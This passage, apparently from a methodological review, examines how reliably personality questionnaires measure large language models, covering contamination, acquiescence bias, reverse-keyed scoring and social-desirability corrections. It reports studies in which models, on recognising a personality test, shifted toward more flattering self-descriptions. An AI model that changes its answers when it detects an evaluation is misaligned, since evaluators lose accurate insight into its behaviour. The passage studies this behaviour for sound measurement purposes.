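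The designs also differ. Gupta and colleagues changed the prompt and kept everything else fixed. Huang and colleagues averaged each instruction over 500 combinations of the other changes, so an effect that raises scores in some combinations and lowers them in others would mostly cancel out. Even so, two of their sets of paraphrases gave extraversion scores that differed by about 0.4 points. Huang and colleagues offer another explanation, that Gupta's team picked the most common answer from 5 or 10 samples instead of averaging. This seems to be a misreading, because Gupta's team discussed that method but ran the models at a temperature close to 0.

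The favourable verdict also fits GPT-3.5-Turbo better than the other models. GPT-4-Turbo's standard deviations were between 0.72 and 0.87. On openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, they were larger than the standard deviations between people, so GPT-4-Turbo fails Huang's standard on three of the five traits.

How stable a score needs to be depends on the claim it has to support. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 4.13 for agreeableness with a standard deviation of 0.38, so its average is about three standard deviations above the midpoint of the scale. This is enough to say that the model usually describes itself as agreeable. But one version of the questionnaire isn't enough to rank it against the other three models, because the four averages lie between 4.07 and 4.30, and every model's score varied across versions by more than the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

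### Questionnaires that models already know

Popular questionnaires appear widely online and in the scientific literature, so they are probably in models' training data. A model could then give a stable score by repeating a familiar pattern of answers. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for this in 21 models and four questionnaires on personality, values, moral foundations and the dark triad.

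Few models could recite an item when given its number, and they often paraphrased or refused. They did better when Han and colleagues hid one key word of an item. On average they supplied the right word 41 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 82 percent of the time on the BFI-44. The models were nearly perfect at naming the trait an item measures, with an average accuracy score of 0.95 out of 1.

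Han and colleagues then gave the models a target score for each item and asked them to choose the answer that would produce it, taking reverse-keying into account. On the BFI-44, the models missed the target by about a third of a point on average, and five of them, including GPT-5, hit essentially every target.

Memorisation doesn't explain all of this. Anyone who understands English can guess that an item about tidying up measures conscientiousness, and a model that can reverse a scale can aim for a target score on a questionnaire it has never seen. The models' ability to fill in missing words is better evidence that they have seen the questionnaire, though context helps there too. Han and colleagues also told the models what score to aim for. They leave it to later research to test whether models adjust their answers without being asked.

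*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, using questionnaires in Lithuanian. Models rarely recalled the items verbatim, and those that recalled more did no better (correlation −.04), so verbatim memorisation explains very little here. However, the models may have known the English versions.

Paraphrasing the items is a partial check. If a model scores high on the published items and much lower on good paraphrases, it was probably relying on the familiar text. But if the scores are similar, the model may still have recognised what each item measures and which answer looks best, since a good paraphrase preserves both.

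### What a stable score leaves open

A score that changes with the wording is evidence against a disposition, or at least can't be evidence for one. But a stable score doesn't establish a disposition, because a description that fits everyone gets accepted every time. Forer's students would presumably have agreed again that they were self-critical if he had asked them a week later, with different wording and in a different order.

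To illustrate how much the check achieves, using invented numbers, suppose that three explanations of a high agreeableness score are equally likely at first and that the score then proves stable.

| Explanation | Chance before the check | Chance of a stable score if it is true | Chance after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident of the prompt | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| Learned self-description | 33% | 95% | 47.5% |
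| Real disposition | 33% | 95% | 47.5% |

The check nearly rules out the possibility that the score is an accident of the prompt, but it can't distinguish between the other two explanations, because both predict a stable score. A stricter check wouldn't help if a model that has learned to call itself kind does so under every wording.

A score can be very stable because the model always chooses the top of the scale. For example, a model that answers 5 to every favourable item has a standard deviation of zero. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models gave steadier but also more extreme scores, and they suspect that the scale's ceiling explains some of the steadiness. Similarly, close agreement among the items of a trait may come from direction bias. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, count a simulated respondent as unrealistic if it never changes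 its answer to a repeated question, because people sometimes do.

A model's self-description can also stay nearly the same while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played assigned characters through long conversations. Between the 6th and 18th turns, the self-reports of the most pronounced characters changed by an average of only 0.20 points, while observers' ratings of how strongly those characters came across fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character.

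## Removing the tendency to answer towards one end of the scale

A model that tends to answer towards the upper end of the scale will do so under every wording and in every order, so its score can be stable and still carry no information about the trait. Chidichimo and colleagues found signs of this in Scout, one of the models they tested as stand-ins for human respondents. Scout repeated its answers to duplicate personality items more consistently than people do. It also answered opposite statements on the same side of the midpoint more often than people, who do so about 8 percent of the time.

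Direction bias can be a tendency to agree, which psychologists call "acquiescence" or "yea-saying", or a tendency to disagree, which they call "nay-saying". *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* describes some young people who choose 4 and 5 far more often than 1 and 2 whatever the item is about, and others who do the opposite.

### Why it takes reverse-keyed items to see it

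Suppose a model averages 4.4 on agreeableness items such as "I am considerate". It may be describing itself as considerate, or it may lean towards the upper end of the scale whatever the item. More items of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict high answers. A reverse-keyed item such as "I find fault with people" can, because a model that describes itself as agreeable would answer low, while one that leans upwards would answer high.

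*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when models decide to act, credits this method to the psychologist Lee Cronbach in 1946 and shows why one wording isn't enough. When asked whether using a tool would be a wise choice, some models answered yes only 15 to 20 percent of the time, which makes them look reluctant. The same models also mostly answered no when asked whether using it would be unwise or a mistake, or whether the person should avoid it, so they appeared to favour using it in 75 to 90 percent of cases.

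Reversing the answer options for the whole questionnaire does not remove this tendency. If 1 means "strongly agree", a model that tends to choose high numbers will disagree with everything, so its answers to forward and reverse-keyed items will still be positively correlated. Meyer and colleagues got much the same results with the options reversed. They suggest reversing the scale for only half of the items, which would save researchers from writing new ones, but this is untested.

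### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues express an answer x as a sum:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5) and θ is the respondent's trait level. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The respondent's direction bias b is positive for a lean towards the upper end, and ε is the noise in a single answer.

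Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The forward-keyed items then average θ + b, and the reverse-keyed items average 2m − θ + b. A higher trait level raises the first average and lowers the second, while a higher bias raises both. If F and R are the two averages, before the scorer reverses anything, the trait and the bias can be worked out separately:

trait estimate = m + (F − R)/2

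bias estimate = (F + R)/2 − m

Two invented models show the difference this makes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average on forward-keyed items (F) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Average on reverse-keyed items (R) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Trait estimate | 3 + (4.4 − 1.8)/2 = 4.3 | 3 + (4.4 − 3.6)/2 = 3.4 |
| Bias estimate | (4.4 + 1.8)/2 − 3 = 0.1 | (4.4 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 1.0 |

The models look identical on the forward-keyed items but differ on the opposite statements. Model A disagrees with the opposite statements almost as strongly as it agrees with the forward-keyed ones, while model B tends to agree with both kinds.

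The usual way of scoring already removes some of the bias. Once the scorer has reversed the answers to reverse-keyed items, those items average θ − b. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the total score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, so the bias disappears when exactly half of the items are reverse-keyed. The same two models would get these scores on questionnaires with different keying:

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Model A | Model B |
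|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| 20% | 4.36 | 4.00 |
| 36% (the BFI-44 as a whole) | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| 50% | 4.30 | 3.40 |
| 100% | 4.20 | 2.40 |

Model B looks very agreeable on one questionnaire and rather disagreeable on another, although its way of answering never changes. Someone could therefore get the result they wanted by choosing which items to include.

Some newer questionnaires balance forward and reverse-keyed items. The BFI-2, an updated version of the Big Five Inventory, has equal numbers of each for every trait, so the bias cancels out of the scores, as *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* points out. The 240 items Contreras wrote about the behaviour of language models are also roughly balanced.

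Balance may not cancel the bias completely. *Measuring single constructs by single items* notes that the bias would have to be equally strong for both kinds of item and work the same way when an item contains a negation, which is improbable. The items also have to be real opposites. One of Contreras's forward-keyed items for verbosity is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and a reverse-keyed one is "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question". A model that adds background only when a question is complex could agree with both without any bias.

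Another complication is that no average can be above 5 or below 1, so the size of the bias and the trait estimate's distance from the midpoint can't add up to more than 2. A model that answers 5 to everything gets a bias of 2 and a trait estimate of exactly 3. Its answers contain no information about agreeableness, so the 3 isn't evidence that it is moderately agreeable.

### Early evidence from three models

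Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. They report that models often agree with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Dorner and colleagues (2023) report the same pattern in *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*

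Sühr and colleagues measured "agree bias" by reversing the scores on reverse-keyed items, then subtracting their average from the average on forward-keyed items. The difference should be about 0 for an unbiased respondent and is 4 for one who always answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. In Meyer's notation, it is (θ + b) − (θ − b) = 2b, or twice the bias estimate.

People's agree bias averaged close to 0. GPT-4's was 0.6, and GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's were about 1.5, which correspond to bias estimates of 0.3 and 0.75. The values for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were significantly different from people's. GPT-4's was higher than 89 percent of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

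### Comparing 56 models with 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues asked how much of the difference between models comes from this bias. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 models and used an existing set of answers from 20,993 people. For each trait, they calculated the correlation ρ between respondents' forward and reverse averages.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reverse averages, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages will be high or low together, and the correlation will be positive. When trait and bias are independent and there are enough items to average out the noise, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is

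bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means that none of the variation is bias, 0 means that half of it is, and +1 means that all of it is.

| Trait | ρ in people | ρ in models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 − .82)/2 = 9 percent in people and (1 + .68)/2 = 84 percent in models. Across the five traits, the share ranges from 9 to 16 percent in people and from 81 to 90 percent in models.

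Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Leaving them out lowers the models' correlations to between +.55 and +.74, which still gives bias shares of 78 to 87 percent. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", and language models handle negation unreliably, but the correlations barely changed when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed items with negations.

Models can still differ in ways other than how they use a scale. In *Machine individuality*, models rated words rather than themselves, and their deviations on particular words made up 16.9 percent of all variation on average.

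### How the bias makes a questionnaire look reliable

Psychologists usually check whether the items for a trait agree with one another, often using Cronbach's alpha, where a value of .7 or more is generally considered acceptable. A model's direction bias can also produce this agreement, because it pushes the answers to all forward-keyed items the same way.

Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 scales and tasks: the Big Five scales and 24 measures of willingness to take risks. On those with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha in the models was between .85 and .96, which would normally pass for excellent reliability. On those where about half the items were reverse-keyed, the average correlation between items fell to nearly zero, and alpha was as low as −.52.

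In models, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items across the 29 measures, so the keying almost completely determined how reliable a measure looked. In people the correlation was −.41, so balanced scales look somewhat less consistent for them too, perhaps because reversed items are slightly worse measures of the trait.

The pattern held for all ten ways Meyer and colleagues questioned the models, with correlations between −.83 and −.95. It also held for tasks that don't involve self-description. In a choice between lotteries, for example, if the risky option is always labelled B, a respondent who likes risk gives the same answers as one who prefers the label B. If the risky option is A in some problems and B in others, only the respondent who likes risk will switch labels.

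Sühr and colleagues had given a similar warning about reliability. When they had models answer the BFI-2 as 100 different personas, alphas ranged from .70 to .94, even though the answers did not fit the five-trait structure found in people. A high alpha in a report on a language model therefore means little unless the report also states how the items were keyed.

### Larger and proprietary models

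Much of the panel consisted of small models, and the evidence is mixed on whether larger models also have the bias. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, bias decreased slightly with size, but the correlations were weak (−.14 to −.25) and not significant for any trait.

The ten proprietary models (three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok) showed significantly less bias than the open models on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion.

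This comparison favors the models, because the estimate for a single person includes careless answers unrelated to any lasting bias. Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average person, for whom such noise cancels out, and found that the proprietary models were more biased than the average person on every trait.

Meyer and colleagues also calculated two profiles for each model, one from forward-keyed items only and one from reverse-keyed items only. The gap between them is twice the bias. Even leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had substantial gaps, and the gaps were larger for risk-taking than for personality. The researchers suspect this is because training data contain more about personality questionnaires than about measures of risk-taking.

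### Bias or misreading

A model that misunderstands some reverse-keyed items could also produce a high bias estimate. Two papers suggest that these items are harder for models. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, models that answered on behalf of employees matched real employees slightly less well on reverse-keyed items than on forward-keyed ones. A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point of the scale instead of writing an answer. Twelve were less certain on reverse-keyed items.

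However, misreading and direction bias should produce different patterns in the answers. Suppose a model has no direction bias and describes itself as very agreeable (4.5) and very calm (1.5 for neuroticism), but answers a third of the reverse-keyed items as if they were forward-keyed.

| | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| Forward average | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Reverse average | (1.5 + 1.5 + 4.5)/3 = 2.5 | (4.5 + 4.5 + 1.5)/3 = 3.5 |
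| Bias estimate | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Trait estimate | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Misreading produces bias estimates with opposite signs for agreeableness and neuroticism, whereas a real lean towards high numbers would make both positive. A researcher can check a single model by comparing the two estimates. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within a questionnaire, so misreading is unlikely to be the main explanation. When it does occur, misreading also pulls both trait estimates towards the midpoint, so the correction makes the model's self-description look less pronounced than it is.

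### Which way the bias runs

Sühr and colleagues suggested that the bias might come from the part of post-training that rewards replies people rate highly. If raters prefer models that agree with them, models might also learn to agree with questionnaire items.

A learned habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation, because many models lean the other way. Meyer and colleagues found models on both sides of zero. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports that 29 of 37 models leaned more towards agreement than the employees they were simulating, and 8 leaned less. The shifts ranged from −0.54 to +1.26 standard deviations of the human bias and averaged +0.24.

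The bias also depends on the question format. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions in several languages, with two opposite wordings, and took half the difference as the bias. With plain questions, the models leaned towards "no" in every combination of model and language, by 11 percentage points on average. How strongly they leaned depended mostly on the particular combination, so a bias estimate from an English questionnaire may not hold for a translation.

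Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also reports a lean towards "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. The study asked five models 3,394 questions each about legal texts. But for the two wordings that are true opposites, "Do you agree that ..." and "Do you disagree that ...", its counts show a lean towards "yes" in four of the five models. A model that answers only by content should say yes to one or the other, so half of its answers overall should be yes. GPT-4o said yes 49 percent of the time, and the other four models did so 60 to 65 percent of the time. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing each "no" to the "disagree" question with the model's choices of the second option under a neutral wording, but a "no" to that question corresponds to the first option.

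This bias can be towards either end of the scale, regardless of an item's content, so it is neither flattery nor the Barnum effect. A model that tends to disagree would reject both "I am considerate" and "I find fault with people".

The correction also does not remove desirability bias, the tendency to pick flattering answers, from the trait estimate. A model that always picks the most flattering answer would give "I am considerate" a 5 and "I find fault with people" a 1. Its bias estimate would be (5 + 1)/2 − 3 = 0, and its trait estimate would be 3 + (5 − 1)/2 = 5, the highest possible.

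### Why the bias does not explain a high average profile

The 84 percent figure for neuroticism is the share of the differences between models that is due to bias, not the share of each model's score. Suppose ten assistants all have a trait level of exactly 4.3 for agreeableness, with biases spread evenly from −0.5 to +0.5. Their forward and reverse averages would correlate perfectly, and the bias share would be 100 percent, but all ten would have a trait estimate of 4.3.

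A high bias share can therefore mean that the models are very biased, that they hardly differ in the trait, or both. Zierahn and colleagues found small differences between models, which fits the second possibility. *Plausible but Not Valid* also fits it. In that study, each model answered as many simulated employees with different profiles. With these varied respondents, answers to forward and reverse-keyed statements about change at work were negatively correlated in all 31 models that the researchers checked, as they should be in people.

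The mix of models limits what the study can show about the usual profile. Most of the 56 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and their trait estimates clustered near the midpoint instead of at the agreeable, calm end. Some of that clustering occurs because a model with a large bias has little room left on the scale for a high trait estimate. The ten proprietary models are closer to the assistants that most people use, but Meyer and colleagues considered ten too few for separate statistical tests.

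The size of the correction depends on the assistant's bias and on the questionnaire. Sühr's result for GPT-3.5 corresponds to a bias of 0.75. On a scale with the BFI-44's overall share of reverse-keyed items, this bias would raise the score by 0.27 × 0.75 = 0.2 points. Huang and colleagues' average of 4.13 for GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreeableness would fall to about 3.9, still well above the midpoint. With GPT-4's bias of 0.3, the correction would be only 0.08 points. On a scale with no reverse-keyed items, the corrections would be the full 0.75 and 0.3, and a reader could not calculate them from the answers.

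## Measuring and reducing the pull of flattering answers

Of the reasons people accept a Barnum description, flattery is the most likely to affect a model answering a questionnaire. Questionnaire items are less vague than horoscopes, and nobody tells the model that they describe it. But agreeing with some items makes the respondent look better than agreeing with others, and developers train assistants on judgements about which replies are good.

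### Edwards's finding

In 1953, the psychologist Allen Edwards had one group of students rate how desirable various traits were and asked another group whether the traits described them. The more desirable the first group rated a trait, the more students in the second group said it described them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes his later description of people's tendency "to attribute to themselves statements which are desirable" and to reject undesirable ones.

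The finding has held up with newer questionnaires. Pedregon (2008), in *The correlation between social desirability and endorsement rate of test items*, split 286 participants into four groups. One group rated how desirable the items were, and the other three rated how well the items described themselves, their friends and family, or people in general. On a short Big Five questionnaire, desirability correlated at .81 with the self-ratings and at .80 with the ratings of friends and family, but below .45 with the ratings of people in general. This resembles the Barnum experiments in which participants found a sketch truer of themselves than of other people.

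A correlation of .81 doesn't show that anyone lied. Most people may well be fairly considerate, and people may call a behaviour desirable partly because it is normal. The correlation is also across items, so it can't show which respondents flatter themselves most.

Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, analysed almost 4,000 sets of answers to three Big Five questionnaires, along with two scales meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably. The items with the highest average ratings also tended to be the ones that these people rated especially highly, with correlations between .22 and .51. To explain this, Bäckström and Björklund imagine two equally extraverted people, Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair. Jill responds only to what an item describes. Jack also responds to how popular he feels the item is, so he rates himself higher than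 Jill on popular items and the same as her on neutral ones. The items most like Barnum statements are therefore often the ones most open to flattering answers.

### Turning the finding into a check

To apply this to a model, a researcher needs a desirability rating for every item and can then correlate the ratings with the model's answers. The answers should be the original ones, before any reverse-scoring. A constant direction bias doesn't affect the result, because adding the same amount to every answer leaves the correlation unchanged.

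The ratings below come from *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) and run from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). The answers are invented.

| Item | Desirability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others | 9.00 | 5 | 5 |
| Make friends easily | 8.07 | 4 | 2 |
| Am easy to satisfy | 6.63 | 4 | 3 |
| Don't talk a lot | 4.98 | 3 | 5 |
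| Worry about things | 2.70 | 2 | 4 |
| Have a sharp tongue | 2.58 | 1 | 4 |
| **Correlation with desirability** | | **.96** | **−.20** |

Model A's answers follow desirability almost perfectly, while model B's answers describe it as respectful, quiet, anxious and sharp-tongued. A real check would need many more items.

A low correlation is good evidence that flattery isn't driving the answers, but a high one is ambiguous, because a model that really was respectful, friendly and mild would answer just like model A. The .81 for people is also a better baseline than zero.

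Comparing items for the same trait helps a little. "Cheer people up" (8.68) and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" (6.65) both measure extraversion, so a model that endorses only the first may be choosing the more desirable answer. But it may also reject the second because language models don't go to parties. Items that assume an inner life raise the same difficulty, especially in empathy questionnaires.

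Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rate the desirability of every statement 30 times. The two models' average ratings correlated at .99. To compare the models with people, the researchers also had them rate 100 adjectives with known human ratings, and each model's ratings correlated with the human ones at .95. Models are therefore an inexpensive source of desirability ratings, at least for English and for the norms of the people who supplied the comparison ratings. The results also show that these models can identify very accurately which answers look good.

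### Salecha's experiment with batches of items

The best-known early evidence that models act on this knowledge comes from Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch, and varied the batch size from 1 to 20 items. They reasoned that models might take a single item for an ordinary question but would recognise 20 as a personality test.

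GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

| Trait | 1 item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile. GPT-4's scores were fairly ordinary when it was given one item at a time. The usual flattering profile appeared only when it was given many items together.

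All eight models' scores shifted in the desirable direction when the batch size rose from 1 item to 10. The average shift was 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 1.06 for GPT-4. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference, so these stability checks would not have exposed the problem.

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models recognising that they are being evaluated. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as coming from a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for PaLM 2 and 45 percent for GPT-3.5, which also shifted less. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and showed it a single item, its scores shifted about as much as with five items at once. That shift can't come from the model matching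 its answers to one another, which a larger batch also makes possible.

The researchers also tested whether a tendency to agree explained the shift. GPT-4's average shift was 1.15 standard deviations when every item was worded in the forward direction, about the same as with the standard questionnaire, but fell to 0.54 when every item was reversed. Agreement may therefore explain some of the shift, but it can't explain all of it. The reversed items also contained negations, which may have made the flattering answer harder to spot.

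These models are old, and the size of the shift may be quite different in current ones. The experiment is still a reason to report how many items a model was given at once, and to be suspicious of a score that depends on that number.

### Asking for honest and flattering answers

Okada and colleagues measured desirability bias more directly, by asking models for flattering answers. In December 2025 they tested nine models, three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each model answered as 50 invented people, or personas. The researchers drew each persona's Big Five levels at random, with correlations between the traits like those in real people. The prompt described the persona in five sentences, one per trait, using adjectives and degree words such as "extremely" or "a bit".

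Each persona answered under both an honest instruction, to present themselves as they really are, and a "fake-good" instruction, to give a really good impression. Psychologists have long used the same contrast to measure how far people can distort their questionnaire answers.

The questionnaire also had two formats. In one, the model rated 60 statements separately on a scale from 1 to 7. In the other, it saw the same statements as 30 pairs and marked on a 7-point scale which statement in each pair described it better and by how much. Each model completed 200 questionnaires, one for each combination of 50 personas, two instructions and two formats.

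To measure the effect of the instruction on a trait, the researchers subtracted each persona's honest score from its fake-good score. They then divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts:

effect size = mean shift / standard deviation of the shifts

For neuroticism they reversed the sign, so that a positive value always means a move in the desirable direction. Here is the calculation for agreeableness with five invented personas, on a scale where 0 is average:

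| Persona | Honest | Fake-good | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The mean shift is 0.8 and the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.32, so the effect size is 0.8/0.32 = 2.5. Okada and colleagues treat values up to 0.2 as negligible and values above 0.5 as a reason to avoid the format.

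This effect size depends on both how large and how uniform the shifts are. If the personas' scores shifted by an average of only 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the effect size would be 5. It therefore can't be compared with Salecha's 1.20, which is measured in standard deviations of scores among people.

### Pairs of equally flattering statements

Putting statements in pairs doesn't help if one of them is obviously nicer. Given "I respect others" and "I worry about things", a model that wants to look good has an easy choice. Okada and colleagues therefore used an optimisation program to find pairs from different traits with nearly identical desirability ratings. The largest gap within a pair was 0.18 on the nine-point scale, and the average was 0.03. Each trait appears in 12 pairs. Some examples:

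| First statement | Rating | Second statement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (low neuroticism) | 9.00 |
| Get chores done right away (conscientiousness) | 8.07 | Make friends easily (extraversion) | 8.07 |
| Keep in the background (low extraversion) | 4.70 | Do not like poetry (low openness) | 4.63 |
| Cut others to pieces (low agreeableness) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (neuroticism) | 1.02 |

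Testing nine models on five traits gave 45 effect sizes for each format. With separate ratings, all 45 were positive and statistically significant, and they were similar in size to those of people told to fake their answers. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 were significant.

The other 41 effects aren't necessarily zero. With 50 personas and a correction for the number of tests, an effect has to reach about 0.5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues also acknowledge that some models still shifted noticeably under forced choice.

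A format could also prevent faking by making every persona look the same, so the researchers checked how well each format recovered the levels they had given the personas. Under the honest instruction, separate ratings usually recovered them better. Under forced choice, most correlations between assigned and measured levels were still at least .50, which the researchers consider acceptable. The comparison slightly favors separate ratings, because 60 ratings provide twice as many answers as 30 pairs. Okada and colleagues recommend separate ratings when nothing pushes the model to look good, and matched pairs when something does, as in an audit that compares models.

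Forced choice may have other advantages. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, found that it captured differences between models better than separate ratings did, and that its results depended less on temperature. A model also can't agree with everything, because the scale has no "agree" end. It might still favour the statement on the left or the right, so Okada and colleagues randomised which side each statement was on.

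### Why forced-choice totals cannot be compared

The obvious way to score pairs is to give a trait one point whenever the respondent picks its statement. But this hands every respondent the same number of points to divide among the traits. Suppose two invented models compare three traits in three pairs and always pick the statement that fits better:

| Trait | Model A's level | Model A's points | Model B's level | Model B's points |
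|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.8 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.5 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Openness | 4.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | | 3 |

Model A is far more agreeable than model B, but both get 2 points for agreeableness. Model A also gets 0 points for openness, although it is much more open than model B is agreeable. Psychologists call such scores "ipsative" because they compare a respondent's traits only with that respondent's other traits. Ipsative scoring also creates false correlations between traits, because giving a point to one trait takes it from another. With five equally variable traits, the average correlation between the totals is always −1/4, whatever the respondents are like.

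Okada and colleagues used item response theory instead, a family of statistical models that estimate trait levels from the probability of each answer. In their model, each statement has an appeal μ = aθ, where θ is the respondent's level on the trait and a is how strongly the statement reflects it, with a negative sign for reverse-keyed statements. The answer to a pair depends on the difference between the right-hand and left-hand statements:

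η = (μ_right − μ_left)/√2

A respondent with a higher η is more likely to choose an answer towards the right. The researchers fitted this model jointly to the answers that all nine language models gave under both instructions, which puts the scores on a common scale.

However, a common scale can't fully recover information missing from the answers to the pairs. Okada and colleagues matched the statements on desirability, so each of the 30 pairs describes either two desirable ends of traits or two undesirable ones. Suppose a persona is at 0.5 for agreeableness and 0.2 for calmness, and the fake-good instruction raises these to 1.5 and 1.2. If both statements reflect their traits equally strongly, the difference remains 0.3, so the answer stays the same. The scoring can detect a uniform rise only to the extent that some statements reflect their traits more strongly than others. Some of the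 reduction from 45 significant effects to 4 may therefore have come from the format's limited ability to detect such a rise.

The recovery check doesn't rule this out. With neuroticism reversed, the five traits in Okada's personas correlated at .31 on average. A persona's overall level, meaning its average across the traits, therefore accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.31)/5 = 45 percent of the variance in a typical trait. Scores that missed the overall level entirely but captured everything else perfectly would still correlate with the true trait levels at about √0.55 = .74. Matched pairs are therefore less suited to showing that a model is agreeable, conscientious and calm all at once than to showing that, relative to other respondents, it is more agreeable than conscientious.

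### How inflated the default answers are

Okada's experiment measures how far an instruction can push a persona, so a large shift may only show that the model is good at following instructions. The experiment doesn't measure how flattering an assistant's answers about itself are when nobody has given it a persona or told it to make a good impression.

A small shift can be misleading too. An assistant without a persona might score 4.7 for agreeableness under the honest instruction and 4.8 under the fake-good one, either because it is honest and very agreeable or because its supposedly honest answers are already as flattering as it can make them. Personas avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answers for them, but nobody has set right answers for the assistant itself.

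The default scores offer a clue. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives GPT-5's average scores over 20 runs of a Big Five questionnaire, next to the averages for a large human sample. The last column shows the difference in human standard deviations.

| Trait | People | GPT-5 | Difference in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 | 4.69 | +1.1 |
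| Conscientiousness | 3.55 | 4.69 | +1.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 | 3.10 | −0.1 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 | 4.27 | +0.8 |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 | 2.11 | −1.1 |

GPT-5's default scores are well on the flattering side for four of the traits, but average for extraversion. In Okada's experiment, GPT-5's personas raised their extraversion along with every other trait when told to make a good impression. So the default profile isn't simply the one GPT-5 would give to look as good as possible. This suggests that something more specific than flattery shapes the answers, such as a learned self-description. The comparison is rough, since the questionnaires differed and items about enjoying company may not apply well to a program.

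### Making the items less flattering

Another option is to keep rating each item separately but reword the items to sound less flattering. Bäckström and Björklund had psychology students reword items in 10 to 15 minutes. In the example they gave the students, "Love to help others" becomes "Have a need to help others", which still describes a helpful person but sounds less admirable. The researchers chose 99 reworded items for their lower desirability, and 93 of them also got less favourable self-ratings than the originals. The average correlation between the five traits fell from .27 to .09, as one would expect if a wish to look good had been raising all the desirable scores together.

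The new scales were less reliable. Cronbach's alpha fell from .88 to .70 for agreeableness and from .70 to .52 for openness. The correlations between the old and new versions of each scale ranged from .60 to .84.

Bäckström and Björklund (2020), in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, tested a more carefully developed set of neutrally worded items. They rewrote "Like order" as "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order". On a nine-point scale with 5 as neutral, the average desirability was 6.55 for the original items and 5.67 for the reworded ones.

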